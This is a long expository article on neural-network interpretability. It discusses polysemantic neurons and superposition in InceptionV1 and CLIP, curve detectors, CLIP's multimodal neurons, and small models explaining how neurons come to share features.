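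The labels could not have revealed a second meaning, because all four categories concern curves. An image of fur and an image of brickwork would both count as having no curve. To find a second meaning, someone would have to sort the images without curves by what they do show. Fur is one candidate. Curve detectors also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, an unexplained effect the researchers called combing. One explanation they considered was that combing lets curve detectors help detect fur in some contexts, which would be a secondary function. Others were that real curves often have such lines, like the spokes of a wheel, or that combing is a side effect of a convenient way to build the circuit.

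Weak responses matter especially for superposition because a feature of length 1 spread evenly over 100 neurons contributes only 0.1 to each. Neither the optimized images for those neurons nor their top photographs would show the feature. A curve detector could therefore pass every test at high activation and still carry small parts of many other features. The article's conclusion that any secondary function would have to be rare is fair for functions that excite the neuron strongly, but the question was still open at low activations.

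### Building the curve detectors by hand

Researchers can also test their understanding of a neuron by building it themselves. *Curve Circuits*, published on January 30, 2021, describes an "artificial artificial neural network" whose weights the researchers chose instead of training. Olah had already reported in his 2020 conference slides that a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. He called it a clean-room reimplementation, a software engineering term for rebuilding a program without copying its code.

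The circuit starts with Gabor filters. These combine into crude line detectors, which combine into better line detectors and early curve detectors. The final curve detectors draw on both. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but it can be described briefly because most of its neurons are rotated copies of one another. Someone who understands the detector for one orientation largely understands the other nine.

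According to the article, the handmade neurons approximate the natural ones on artificial curves of various radii and orientations, but are less robust to changes in colour and texture. So the described algorithm is enough to produce the main behaviour, and the natural circuit has further weights that make it work on real photographs.

The match adds little evidence of purity, though, because the artificial stimuli contain only curves. A natural neuron that also responded to fur would give the same results on them as one that did not. The success is also hard to extend to polysemantic neurons. The description was short largely because of rotational symmetry, and no such symmetry relates a cat's face to the front of a car.

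### Why bottleneck channels are mixed

Researchers following a circuit through the mixed layers had to deal with the bottlenecks described earlier. *Visualizing Weights*, published on February 4, 2021, explains that these narrow layers are often polysemantic because they compress so much information. In the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b, for example, the 256 channels of mixed3a pass through 32 bottleneck channels. If the branch used all 256 as separate features, their directions in the bottleneck would have to overlap, since a 32-dimensional space has at most 32 independent directions. The architecture would then force superposition, as defined by the matrix test of Elhage and colleagues.

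A small example shows how mixed channels can still serve a clean purpose. Suppose a line detector has activation L and a colour detector has activation C, and two bottleneck channels compute

b₁ = L + C, b₂ = L − C

Both bottleneck channels are polysemantic, because each mixes the line and the colour. A later neuron that adds them receives b₁ + b₂ = 2L, which depends only on the line. Multiplying the weights into the bottleneck by the weights out of it gives an expanded weight of 2 for the line and 0 for the colour, so expanded weights describe the connection across the bottleneck without referring to the mixed channels. In practice, the researchers get expanded weights from the network's gradients, after replacing each non-linear operation with the closest linear one, instead of multiplying the matrices themselves.

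The replacement can give wrong predictions. If L = 1 and C = 3, then b₂ is −2, which the ReLU turns into 0. The later neuron then receives 4 instead of the 2 that the expanded weights predict, because the colour now affects its input. The article suggests checks for such cases, including computing the gradient for a particular image or finding the largest gradient that any input can produce.

Curve detectors show that a neuron can be nearly pure even when all its input comes through a bottleneck. According to *Branch Specialization*, all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5 × 5 branch, which has 96 of the layer's 480 neurons. Random placement would put about six of them there, and the probability of all 30 is less than 1 in 10²⁰. A branch that specializes in curves can ignore most of mixed3a's output, so the bottleneck's 32 channels may be enough for it. *Branch Specialization*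 similarly suggests that it makes sense to keep related features together where parts of a network can exchange only limited information.

This is relevant to the car circuit, where the car signal also had to pass through bottlenecks to reach dog neurons. A bottleneck alone doesn't make the neurons behind it polysemantic. Whether they become polysemantic presumably depends on how many features the branch needs, which nobody had counted for mixed4d.

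### The long tail of small weights

A neuron in the 5 × 5 branch of mixed3b has 256 × 25 = 6,400 expanded weights to mixed3a. That is too many to interpret, so the researchers generally looked at the largest. For instance, the interactive diagrams in the early-vision article show a neuron's 50 strongest connections to the previous layer.

*Visualizing Weights* says that this leaves out a long tail of small weights, and that the authors did not know how much those weights mattered. Polysemantic neurons made them suspect "a very important and subtle story" there. The article does not explain why, but a simple calculation shows how small weights could matter. Suppose a neuron has ten weights of 0.5 and 246 weights of 0.02. If every input fires at 1, the large weights contribute 5 and the small ones contribute 4.92. If the small weights had random signs, they would mostly cancel, typically leaving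 a total of about 0.3.

So the tail of small weights matters if those weights work together, and superposition is one reason they might. If an earlier layer spreads a feature thinly over many neurons, a later neuron needs many small weights in the right pattern to read it. A researcher who looks only at the largest weights, or only at the strongest activations, would miss the feature. Small weights could also be a harmless by-product of overlapping features, which later researchers studied as "interference weights".

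Summarizing thousands of weights with a few components avoids having to choose among them. Two components, one for fine texture and one for coarse, explain much of the weights of six high-low frequency detectors. But components can be polysemantic too. For a boundary detector, the basic version of the method puts fine-to-coarse and coarse-to-fine transitions into the same component. The components also no longer align with the ReLUs, which makes the computation harder to follow.

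The Circuits researchers placed some hope in sparse networks, which have few connections and so no long tail of small weights. In 2021 it was unclear whether findings from a sparse network would hold for an ordinary one. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI pursued the idea in 2025 with sparse language models.

### An outside count of polysemantic neurons

None of this work estimated how common polysemantic neurons are, but Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas did so for a different network in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*. They studied the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained to recognize scenes. They marked and scored regions as in Network Dissection, using the top 0.5% of activations and a dataset with 1,105 labelled concepts.

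A program searched for the formula, rather than the single concept, that best matched each neuron. It took the ten best-matching concepts, extended each with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, kept the ten best results, and repeated this to build formulas of up to ten concepts. Mu and Andreas then read the formulas for 128 randomly chosen neurons. They judged that 40 of them (31%) fired for at least some unrelated concepts and that 88 (69%) had learned a meaningful combination. The margin of error for a sample this size is about eight percentage points either way.

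Judgement affects this estimate more than sampling error does. Of the 88 meaningful neurons, 50 had formulas whose words were plainly related, such as kinds of tower, and ten detected a narrower version of a concept, such as water that is not blue. The other 28 had formulas whose words had no obvious connection. One formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which Mu and Andreas interpreted as a detector for vertical rails, a concept the dataset has no label for. As with 4e:55, the question is whether the different objects share a visual property. A sceptic who rejected all 28 interpretations would count 68 of the 128 neurons, or 53%, as polysemantic.

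The formulas also describe the neurons poorly. The average overlap score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. If a neuron's marked regions and the regions its formula picks out are equally large, a score of 0.099 means that only 18% of each lies inside the other. Mu and Andreas suggest that the rest may be noise, mistakes by the neuron or concepts missing from the dataset. If concepts are missing, a neuron that looks meaningful might also respond to something the dataset doesn't label.

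The search can miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduced a search that always finds it, under the same restrictions on the formulas. When the concepts overlapped, 10 to 40% of the earlier explanations were not the best available. This makes individual formulas less reliable, but it doesn't show whether better ones would raise or lower the share of polysemantic neurons.

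Looking only at the top 0.5% of activations also leaves out the weak responses that were hard to interpret in 3b:379. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and found a formula for each range. They used the same type of network and again inspected 128 neurons, counting a neuron as polysemantic unless its formulas in all five ranges were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard. One responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths.

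The rise from 31% to 85% doesn't show that weak responses are more mixed than strong ones, because each neuron now has five chances to fail. If a neuron had a 31% chance of failing in each range independently, 84% of neurons would fail in at least one. The judgements are also subjective, according to the paper.

In 93% of cases, the formula for the weakest range was a generic one such as "Black OR Blue OR Grey", the kind that the method also produces for untrained networks. La Rosa and colleagues conclude that the neurons either recognize nothing specific at this level or ignore what is there. This fits the idea that many weak responses are noise, but it also fits superposition, since small traces of many different features would have no common label either.

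A count of this kind cannot measure superposition directly because, as Mu and Andreas point out, explanations of single neurons miss any concept that a network distributes over several. But they report one effect that resembles interference. A neuron that contributed to the category "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos, and when they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Igloos rarely appear in corridors, so training would have put little pressure on the network to keep the two meanings apart there. Three other networks trained on the same scenes did not make this error on the same picture, which suggests that the mixture was an accident of this network.

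## March 2021: multimodal neurons in CLIP

InceptionV1 and the scene classifiers that Mu and Andreas studied all learned from fixed lists of categories. CLIP, which OpenAI announced in January 2021, learned from captions, which mention people, places, moods and brands. On March 4, 2021, Goh and colleagues published in the journal Distill a study of CLIP's neurons. They found single neurons that respond to abstract concepts, and many other concepts that CLIP represents only through combinations of neurons. Such combinations let a layer represent more concepts than it has neurons, as superposition would, but they work differently.

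### How CLIP learns from captions

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that turns a text into a vector of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained both networks on 400 million images from the internet and their accompanying texts. To cover many subjects, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 image-text pairs for each word or phrase.

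Training works on batches of N = 32,768 pairs. For image i and text j, the program computes the cosine similarity sᵢⱼ of their vectors. It then turns the similarities into a probability that image i belongs to its own text:

P(text i | image i) = exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ)

where τ is a number that the model learns along with its weights. Training raises this probability and the corresponding one for finding the right image for each text. Each image is therefore a multiple-choice question with 32,768 possible answers. Choosing well among captions about politicians, for instance, requires recognizing the politician.

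The trained model can classify photographs without further training. A user gives the text side a sentence for each category, such as "A photo of a dog", and picks the sentence whose vector is closest to the image's. The best CLIP model classified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly this way, without using any of ImageNet's labelled training examples.

Goh and colleagues examined CLIP models of several sizes and concentrated on RN50x4, whose image encoder is an enlarged version of the ResNet-50 classifier. They studied the 2,560 neurons in the encoder's last convolutional layer. For each neuron, they collected images optimized to activate it, the dataset images that activated it most, and the English words that activated it most when drawn as pictures.

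### Spider-Man and Halle Berry

Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh came across neuron 244 of this layer while looking through dataset examples. It responds to photographs of spiders and people in Spider-Man costumes, to comic-book drawings of the character, and to pictures of the word "spider". The word is part of the image, so the vision side has to recognize it from the pixels. Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal because they respond to one subject in photographs, drawings and writing. For comparison, they describe a person detector in InceptionV1 that responds to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

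Nick Cammarata connected these neurons with recordings from the human brain. *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) reports recordings from eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. Patients saw about 90 images per session, six times each. One cell in a patient's hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman.

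Few of the recorded units behaved like this. Of 993 units, 132 responded to at least one picture, and eight of those responded to both a person and the person's name. Eight of the 51 units that responded consistently to different views of a subject did so for two subjects, as a polysemantic neuron would. However, some "units" were mixed signals from several nearby cells that the researchers could not separate. Six of the 21 mixed signals showed responses to two subjects, compared with two of the 30 single cells, so some of the double responses may come from neighbouring cells that each respond to one subject. CLIP does not have this problem, because a program can read each neuron's activation exactly.

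Quian Quiroga and colleagues also warned against assuming that a cell represents only one person. If each cell responded to just one of the thousands of people and things a patient knows, a set of 90 pictures would rarely include the right one. They found such pictures quickly, which suggests that each cell responds to several people or things. Some of these are associated with each other. *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* describes a cell that responded to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. Similarly, CLIP has a Barack Obama neuron that also fires, more weakly, for Michelle Obama.

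CLIP's Spider-Man neuron and the Halle Berry cell are similar in what excites them, but less so than the comparison suggests. The Halle Berry cell distinguished the actress from the character she played, whereas CLIP's neuron responds to both Spider-Man and spiders.

### Why the Spider-Man neuron does not count as polysemantic

Goh and colleagues describe neurons like the one that responds to a spider, a man in a red suit and the word "spider" as extreme examples of multifaceted neurons. These three things look less alike than a cat's face and the front of a car, but they are related, and Goh and colleagues reserve "polysemantic" for neurons that respond to unrelated things. They compare CLIP's neurons to the topic features of language models, which are active when a text is about a certain subject. Such a neuron responds to things that people mention in similar contexts. For example, a neuron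 for mornings also fires for pictures of breakfast.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" considers two terms from neuroscience for CLIP's neurons and prefers neither. A "grandmother neuron" is a hypothetical cell that responds only to one's grandmother, and CLIP's neurons have too many associations to fit that term. "Concept neuron" fits better, but the researchers feared it would encourage people to read too much into the neurons.

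The comparison with topics changes what counts as related. The debate about 4e:55 was whether cats and cars share a visual property. A CLIP neuron whose facets have nothing visual in common is still not called polysemantic if they are about the same subject. By the visual standard, far more CLIP neurons would be polysemantic. InceptionV1 might have fewer polysemantic neurons if they were judged by topic.

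Captions can also connect subjects that are unrelated in the world. One CLIP neuron responds to pictures of the words "terrorism" and "attack" and also to "Islam" and "Muslim". Readers could call the neuron polysemantic if they regard the two pairs as unrelated, or a topic feature that reproduces a prejudice if they go by which words people on the internet use together.

Goh and colleagues measured such associations across the whole layer. They rendered words as images, recorded every neuron's activation, and subtracted the average over 10,000 English words. Without this subtraction, "terrorism" and "Muslim" have a cosine similarity of about 0.98, mostly because both images show black letters on white. After it, "terrorist" and "Muslims" still have a similarity of 0.52. But this measure cannot show whether a neuron's facets are related, because exciting the same neuron itself makes two words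 more similar. An independent test would use similarities from a model trained only on text.

### Fifty neurons judged by eye

To estimate how many neurons have an understandable meaning, Goh and colleagues sorted a sample of 50 from the last convolutional layer into three groups:

| Group | Neurons | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable | 38 | 76% | 64 to 88% |
| Polysemantic, with interpretable facets | 9 | 18% | about 10 to 31% |
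| Not yet interpretable | 3 | 6% | about 2 to 16% |

They published the first interval, which matches the usual formula p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula is less reliable for small counts, so the other two intervals use Wilson's version:

[p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.18, n = 50 and z = 1.96, the Wilson score interval is 0.098 to 0.308. In a layer of 2,560 neurons, that would be about 250 to 790 polysemantic neurons.

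The intervals account only for sampling error, so they would be just as narrow if the judges had been too generous with every neuron. In BERT, random directions had looked as meaningful as neurons to people who saw only top examples. The 76% figure for CLIP therefore needs a comparison with random directions judged by the same people in the same way. Goh and colleagues report that neurons were more interpretable than random directions in their experience, but they give no rate for the directions.

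The 18% figure is also hard to compare with Mu and Andreas's finding that 31% of neurons in a scene classifier were polysemantic. Mu and Andreas read formulas built from labelled concepts, whereas Goh and colleagues looked at images and words and accepted associations between subjects. The two intervals overlap, and the difference in standards could easily account for any remaining gap between the figures.

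Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, replaced the researchers' impressions with a test. They took 84 random units from each of nine vision models, including InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50 trained by CLIP's method. Crowd workers saw nine images that strongly excited a unit and nine that inhibited it or left it least active, then chose which of two new photographs excited it more. When the example images were photographs, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. If they guessed only when they didn't understand a case, they understood about 60% of the cases, since 0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8.

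None of the newer models did better than InceptionV1. This counts against the hope, which partly motivated the experiment, that larger models would have room to give each feature its own neuron. The scores also fell sharply when the new photographs activated the units less strongly, so people had mostly learned what kinds of images produce the strongest responses.

The test cannot distinguish pure units from polysemantic ones, though. If a unit's nine examples show cats and cars, a person will correctly pick a photograph of a car without thinking that cats and cars have anything in common. A score of 80% is therefore compatible with many polysemantic neurons, and any estimate of their proportion in CLIP still depends on a small sample and someone's judgment of what belongs together.

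### Drawing one facet at a time

Optimized images are hard to use for neurons with so many facets. The earlier remedies were different starting images and the diversity term, but neither lets the researcher choose a facet. Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the image towards a theme such as faces, text, logos or architecture.

The method starts by training a simple linear classifier to tell images of the theme from ordinary photographs, using activations in one of the network's lower layers. This gives a list of weights w, one for each activation in that layer. The program then looks for the image x that maximizes

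f(g(x)) + wᵀ(g(x) ⊙ ∇f(g(x)))

In this formula, g(x) is the lower layer's activations, and f computes the chosen neuron's activation from them. The gradient ∇f measures how much the neuron's activation would change if each lower activation rose slightly, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The product g ⊙ ∇f therefore estimates how much each lower activation contributes to the neuron. The second term rewards contributions from activations typical of the theme.

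A simpler objective, f(g(x)) + wᵀg(x), would reward everything typical of the theme, whether or not it affects the neuron. Suppose the lower layer has one activation for smiles and one for hats, both typical of pictures of faces, so that w = (1, 1). If the neuron under study detects happiness by computing f = 2 × smile, its gradient is (2, 0).

| Image | g(x) | f | Simpler objective | Faceted objective |
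|---|---|---|---|---|
| A smile | (1, 0) | 2 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 2 + 2 = 4 |
| A smile and a large hat | (1, 3) | 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 |

The simpler objective favours the hat, though the happiness neuron ignores it. The faceted objective gains nothing from it.

Visualizing CLIP's emotion neurons with the face theme produced images of smiling, crying and wide-eyed faces. This is good evidence that facial expressions can excite these neurons. But the researcher chooses the theme, and the objective rewards face images even if they excite the neuron only weakly. The images therefore do not show that faces are an important facet of the neuron, or that it responds to faces as strongly as it does to words. Showing either would require measuring the neuron's activations on ordinary images.

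### The Trump neuron at every strength

Donald Trump was the only person with a dedicated neuron in every CLIP model Goh and colleagues examined. They studied this neuron as Cammarata had studied curve detectors, by labelling images from every range of activation without seeing the activations. The share of images in a range that fall into a category estimates the conditional probability P(category | activation in this range). Activations in the extreme ranges are so rare that finding enough examples requires searching millions of images.

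Cammarata labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron. More than 90% of those with an activation above 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, including caricatures, effigies and campaign hats. To compare individuals, the researchers also searched the web for photographs of people speaking at a microphone. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, who had worked closely with Trump, activated the neuron less strongly than Trump did.

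Images related to black and gay rights strongly inhibited the neuron, but the sample contained only four of them. The researchers therefore took the first ten results of two image searches, for "black rights" and "gay rights", without looking at the activations first. These images inhibited the neuron by roughly three to six standard deviations.

The plots show what a given activation probably means, which is the neuron's precision. They give little information about its recall, the share of Trump images that excite it strongly. Suppose that, in a million images, ten excite the neuron strongly and nine of these show Trump. Another 100,000 excite it weakly, and 100 of these show Trump. The strong activations are 90% Trump, but they include only nine of the 109 Trump images. Among the weak activations, one image in a thousand shows Trump, so a sample of 50 would probably contain none. To address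 this, Goh and colleagues also compared activations for photographs chosen for their subject, as in the search for speakers at microphones.

The result was less clear for a neuron that responds most strongly to the word "Ghana". Using more than 400 labelled images, the researchers found that flags, country names and other national symbols caused its strongest activations. Medium activations were much more common, and most of the images that caused them seemed to be about people's ethnicity. The researchers suggest that ethnicity is weaker evidence of a region than a flag, but flags are rare and every image of a person contains evidence of ethnicity.

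This was the first neuron they had studied closely in which the subject changed so distinctly with activation strength. Curve detector 3b:379 showed no such change. The sample of 50 relied on the images and words that excite each neuron most, so it could have missed changes like this one.

### Concepts without a neuron of their own

Radford and colleagues had tested CLIP on matching photographs of celebrities to 2,000 names, and RN50x4 chose the right name for 37.3% of the photographs, compared with 0.05% expected from guessing. According to Goh and colleagues, CLIP represents the vast majority of the people it recognizes with combinations of neurons, often ones for related subjects, rather than with a neuron for each person. The Trump neuron's weak response to Mike Pence, for example, is part of how the layer represents Pence.

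They examined such combinations most closely for emotions, because English has far more words for emotions than CLIP's vision side has emotion neurons. The vision and text sides meet in a score for how well an image fits a text. With some simplification, this score is

score = (x_imgᵀ W x_text) / (‖x_img‖ ‖x_text‖)

where x_img lists the activations of the layer under study, x_text is the vector for the text, and W is a matrix of learned weights. For a fixed text, W x_text gives one weight for each image neuron. The researchers computed these weights for sentences such as "I am feeling jealous", then used a regression that favours few neurons to find the ones that best distinguish each emotion from the others. The results read like equations:

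- jealous = success + grumpy
- bored = relaxed + grumpy
- surprised = celebration + shock
- intimate = soft smile + heart − sick

The simplified formula ignores, among other things, how CLIP combines different positions in the image. To check it, the researchers showed the model a blank image and raised the activation of the top neuron in each equation. The score for the corresponding emotion word rose. *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) later reported that changing such neurons in another kind of model could remove concepts from image captions.

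The equations simplify the model. The regression tends to produce equations with few terms and drops small weights, and the researchers removed some neurons by hand because those neurons responded to pairs of letters or words. The equation for "jealous" describes the weights that CLIP gives to neurons when it compares an image with that word. It does not show that photographs of jealous people excite both the success neuron and the grumpy neuron.

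In a second experiment, Goh and colleagues tested how well a few neurons could identify an image's category. They trained a linear classifier to recognize ImageNet's thousand categories from this layer, with a penalty that left each category about three neurons on average. The correct category was among the classifier's top five guesses for 56.4% of the photographs, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. One neuron for string instruments gave evidence for guitars, violins, cellos and banjos, and other neurons distinguished these from one another. There are about 2.8 billion ways to choose three neurons from the layer's 2,560, far more than a thousand categories require.

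A classifier limited to three neurons per category scored 56.4%, which was low by the standards of the time. The best CLIP model, a larger one, reached 95% on the same measure without any training on ImageNet. Some of the difference comes from the size of the model, but much of what a layer represents probably lies in smaller contributions from many more neurons. The classifier leaves out these contributions, which could contain superposition.

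Relying on a few neurons also makes a classifier easy to fool. A neuron for waste containers responds to the word "trash", so the researchers printed this word eight times on photographs of other things. A linear classifier then chose "waste container" for 95.4% of them, although the letters changed less than 8% of the pixels. This error does not require unrelated features to share a neuron, because the word and the object belong to the same topic, though it resembles interference in that the neuron fires when its usual object is absent.

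### Composition and superposition

Olah, in his 2023 note on distributed representations, separates two ways of spreading information over neurons. In composition, several features are active together and jointly describe something, as green and square describe a green square. In superposition, the features themselves share neurons, and there can be more features than neurons. The following codes for four colours and four shapes, adapted from his examples, show the difference:

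| Code | Neurons needed | Response to a green square | Can a weighted sum detect "green"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neuron for each coloured shape | 16 | One neuron | Yes |
| Composition: one neuron for each colour and each shape | 8 | The green neuron and the square neuron | Yes |
| Superposition: an arbitrary on-off pattern for each coloured shape | 4 | A pattern such as 1011 | Usually not |

The compositional code represents 16 coloured shapes with eight neurons, but it has only eight features. A coloured shape is not an additional feature, because its colour and shape already describe it completely. No two features overlap, and every neuron is pure. The code in the last row, however, has more features than neurons, because it treats each of the 16 coloured shapes as a separate feature.

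Whether a code counts as superposition can therefore depend on what one lists as a feature. Suppose CLIP had just two neurons, for success and grumpiness, and represented jealousy by activating both. The directions are (1, 0) for success, (0, 1) for grumpiness and (1, 1) for jealousy. With all three on the list, the matrix that Elhage and colleagues use to test for superposition is

WᵀW = [1 0 1; 0 1 1; 1 1 2]

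Its determinant is 1 × (2 − 1) + 1 × (0 − 1) = 0, so it has no inverse and the code counts as superposition. If jealousy is taken off the list, the activations stay the same, but the matrix becomes [1 0; 0 1], which has an inverse, so the code no longer counts as superposition.

The choice of list depends, however, on whether the shared neurons describe the image correctly. If jealousy is a composition, an image that activates the jealousy direction shows signs of both success and grumpiness, and any image that shows both should count as jealous. In the car circuit of InceptionV1, by contrast, the dog neurons that carry the car signal would fire even though no dog is present. If the shared neurons describe the image correctly, the code is compositional. If their activations are misleading until other neurons correct them, unrelated features are sharing neurons, as the superposition hypothesis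 predicts.

The Trump neuron's response to photographs of Mike Pence falls between these cases. The response is strictly an error, because the photographs do not show Trump, but it carries correct information about the topic. It looks like superposition if the neuron represents Trump himself, and like composition if the neuron represents Trump's political circle.

The two codes are easy to confuse because both spread one concept over several neurons and use each neuron for several concepts. For example, the string-instrument neuron that contributes to both "violin" and "banjo" is shared but not polysemantic. Both codes also let a layer distinguish more things than it has neurons. People therefore often credit "distributed representations" with the advantages of both, but Olah points out that these advantages trade off against each other.

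Their typical errors also differ. In the compositional code, a red circle next to a blue square activates the same four neurons as a red square next to a blue circle. The code fails to bind each colour to its shape, even though no features overlap. *Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) proposes superposition as a cause of binding errors in a model that handles images and text. It measures superposition between two features by adding up, over 1,000 neurons, the share of each neuron's activation that the two features account for. For "red" and "square", a neuron that responds only to "red" adds 1 to this sum, and so does a neuron that responds equally to both and to nothing else. The measure therefore does not distinguish separate neurons from shared ones, and a high value would not show that superposition caused the errors.

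A layer can also use both codes at once. If an image never contains more than one colour, four neurons can represent six colours, each with a different pair of neurons. Another four neurons can represent six shapes in the same way. Together, these eight neurons represent 12 features and 36 coloured shapes. The colours are in superposition with one another, as are the shapes, and a colour and a shape compose. This works because combinations such as "red and green" never occur, which leaves activation patterns free for other features.

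Composition may well explain most of the concepts that have no neuron in CLIP, but not all of them. According to OpenAI's announcement of the study, staff ran their own photographs through the model, and it often recognized that a photograph came from San Francisco, and sometimes even the neighbourhood. The researchers found no San Francisco neuron, and the weights for the city did not break down neatly into concepts such as "California" and "city". They suspected that the information lay along a direction in activation space or in some more complicated shape.

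This is an anecdote with several possible explanations. San Francisco might share its neurons with unrelated features because the layer has too few neurons. It might instead be a composition of many small but relevant cues, such as hills, fog and house fronts. Or it might have a direction that overlaps with no other feature but does not line up with any neuron. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition as requiring that features overlap and that a single readout rule can still recover each one to within a set error, so this third case would not qualify. A linear classifier trained on labelled photographs could find a San Francisco direction, if there is one, but measuring its overlap with the layer's other features would also require knowing what those features are.

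## 2021 to 2024: other explanations of polysemantic neurons

Goh and colleagues noticed that CLIP's polysemantic neurons often responded to unrelated things with similar names. One neuron responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip, another to Christmas and "ass", and another to actors and velociraptors. A shortage of neurons does not obviously explain why spelling should affect which concepts share a neuron. Over the next three years, researchers described several other ways a neuron can come to respond to unrelated things, some of which do not require a shortage.

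### Neurons joined by spelling

Goh and colleagues called these neurons conjoined. The concepts overlap superficially in one facet, and the neuron generalizes from there to other facets of each concept. For example, the written words "actor" and "raptor" look alike, but photographs of actors and dinosaurs do not. A conjoined neuron therefore falls between a neuron that detects one low-level property, such as a run of letters, and a neuron that detects independent cases, such as OR(cat, car).

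Other findings in CLIP make a link through spelling plausible. A neuron for words ending in "-ing" fires roughly according to how many letters would have to change to produce that ending. When the researchers compared CLIP's responses to pictures of words, the ten words closest to "France" included "French" and "Paris", but also "Francis" and "Pairs". An angel neuron responds to the words "Los Angeles" and to California on a map, apparently extending a link based on spelling to one based on geography.

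The links could still be coincidences, as Goh and colleagues acknowledge, because each concept has many facets that might happen to overlap. Suppose two unrelated words have a one in a thousand chance of looking alike, and each concept has ten words associated with it. Two concepts then have 100 pairs of words, and about 9.5% of unrelated pairs of concepts would have a link by chance. If 18% of the layer's 2,560 neurons are polysemantic, about 44 of them would have a chance link. The article gives three examples of links and no total count. Someone could test for coincidence by shuffling the concepts among the polysemantic neurons and checking whether the real pairings have more links than the shuffled ones.

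If the links are real, Goh and colleagues suggest three possible causes:

- The neuron is a leftover from early training, when the network could not yet tell the two concepts apart in the facet they share.
- The concepts are still hard to tell apart in some images, such as those with very large letters.
- Joining the concepts lets the network pack them more efficiently, "as in the superposition hypothesis".

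Only the last of these explanations involves a shortage of neurons. Copies of the network saved during training could help test the first. If a conjoined neuron is a leftover, it should respond to both written words before it responds to pictures of both things.

The CLIP article calls superposition a hypothesis and lists it as one explanation among several. This wording is also more cautious than in March 2020, when Olah and colleagues, all six of whom worked on the CLIP article, called superposition a "phenomenon".

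Similar spelling can also make a neuron look more polysemantic than it is. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out that in language models, the inputs that seem to show several concepts may all contain the same word. For instance, a neuron that fires for river banks and savings banks might just detect the word "bank". According to the paper, earlier studies of polysemantic neurons had not checked for this.

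### Superposition in small networks

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to provide the unambiguous demonstration that the packing explanation still lacked. Each network compresses a list of feature values x into a shorter list h = Wx and is trained to reconstruct the original as x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b). The researchers generated the features themselves, so they knew every feature, which nobody does for InceptionV1. With five features and two dimensions, a network stored only the two most important features when all were usually active. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, networks never stored more features than they had dimensions. Another model, whose hidden neurons had ReLUs, developed both pure and polysemantic neurons,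 and the polysemantic ones became more common as features became rarer. These results show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but Elhage and colleagues thought it "very unclear" how much carries over to real networks.

### Sharing a neuron by accident

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that a similar small network can develop polysemantic neurons even when it has neurons to spare. They called this incidental polysemanticity. A preliminary report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains how it happens.

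The network has n inputs (one per feature), m hidden neurons, and n outputs, where m is at least as large as n. Each training input contains one feature, which the network has to reproduce at the output. The network has no biases, and its only ReLU is at the output, so hidden neurons can have negative activations.

Let Wᵢ be the vector of weights from feature i to the hidden neurons. The network uses the same weights to read the features back out, so when feature i is present, output j is ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ). All outputs are correct if each vector has length 1 and no two vectors have a positive dot product.

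Giving each feature its own neuron satisfies these conditions, but two features can also share a neuron with opposite signs. With two features and three neurons, for example, the weights could be

W₁ = (1, 0, 0), W₂ = (−1, 0, 0)

Feature 1 then produces the outputs ReLU(1) = 1 and ReLU(−1) = 0, and feature 2 produces 0 and 1. Both results are exactly correct, although the network uses only one of the three neurons.

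Whether features share a neuron depends largely on the random weights at the start. Training includes a penalty on the size of the hidden activations, which favours using few neurons for each feature. Leaving out constant factors and the effect of other features, a weight of size w changes at the rate

(1 − L²)w − λ

where L is the length of the feature's list of weights and λ is the strength of the penalty. The first term grows with the weight, while the penalty is the same for every weight. If L² = 0.9 and λ = 0.01, a weight of 0.3 grows at a rate of 0.02 and a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. The break-even size is 0.1, and it rises as L approaches 1, until only one weight is left. Usually, this is the weight that was largest at the start.

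Two features have their largest starting weight on the same neuron with probability 1/m. Half the time, the two weights have opposite signs and the features can share the neuron. If the signs are the same, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the neuron. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

n(n − 1)/2 × 1/(2m) ≈ n²/4m

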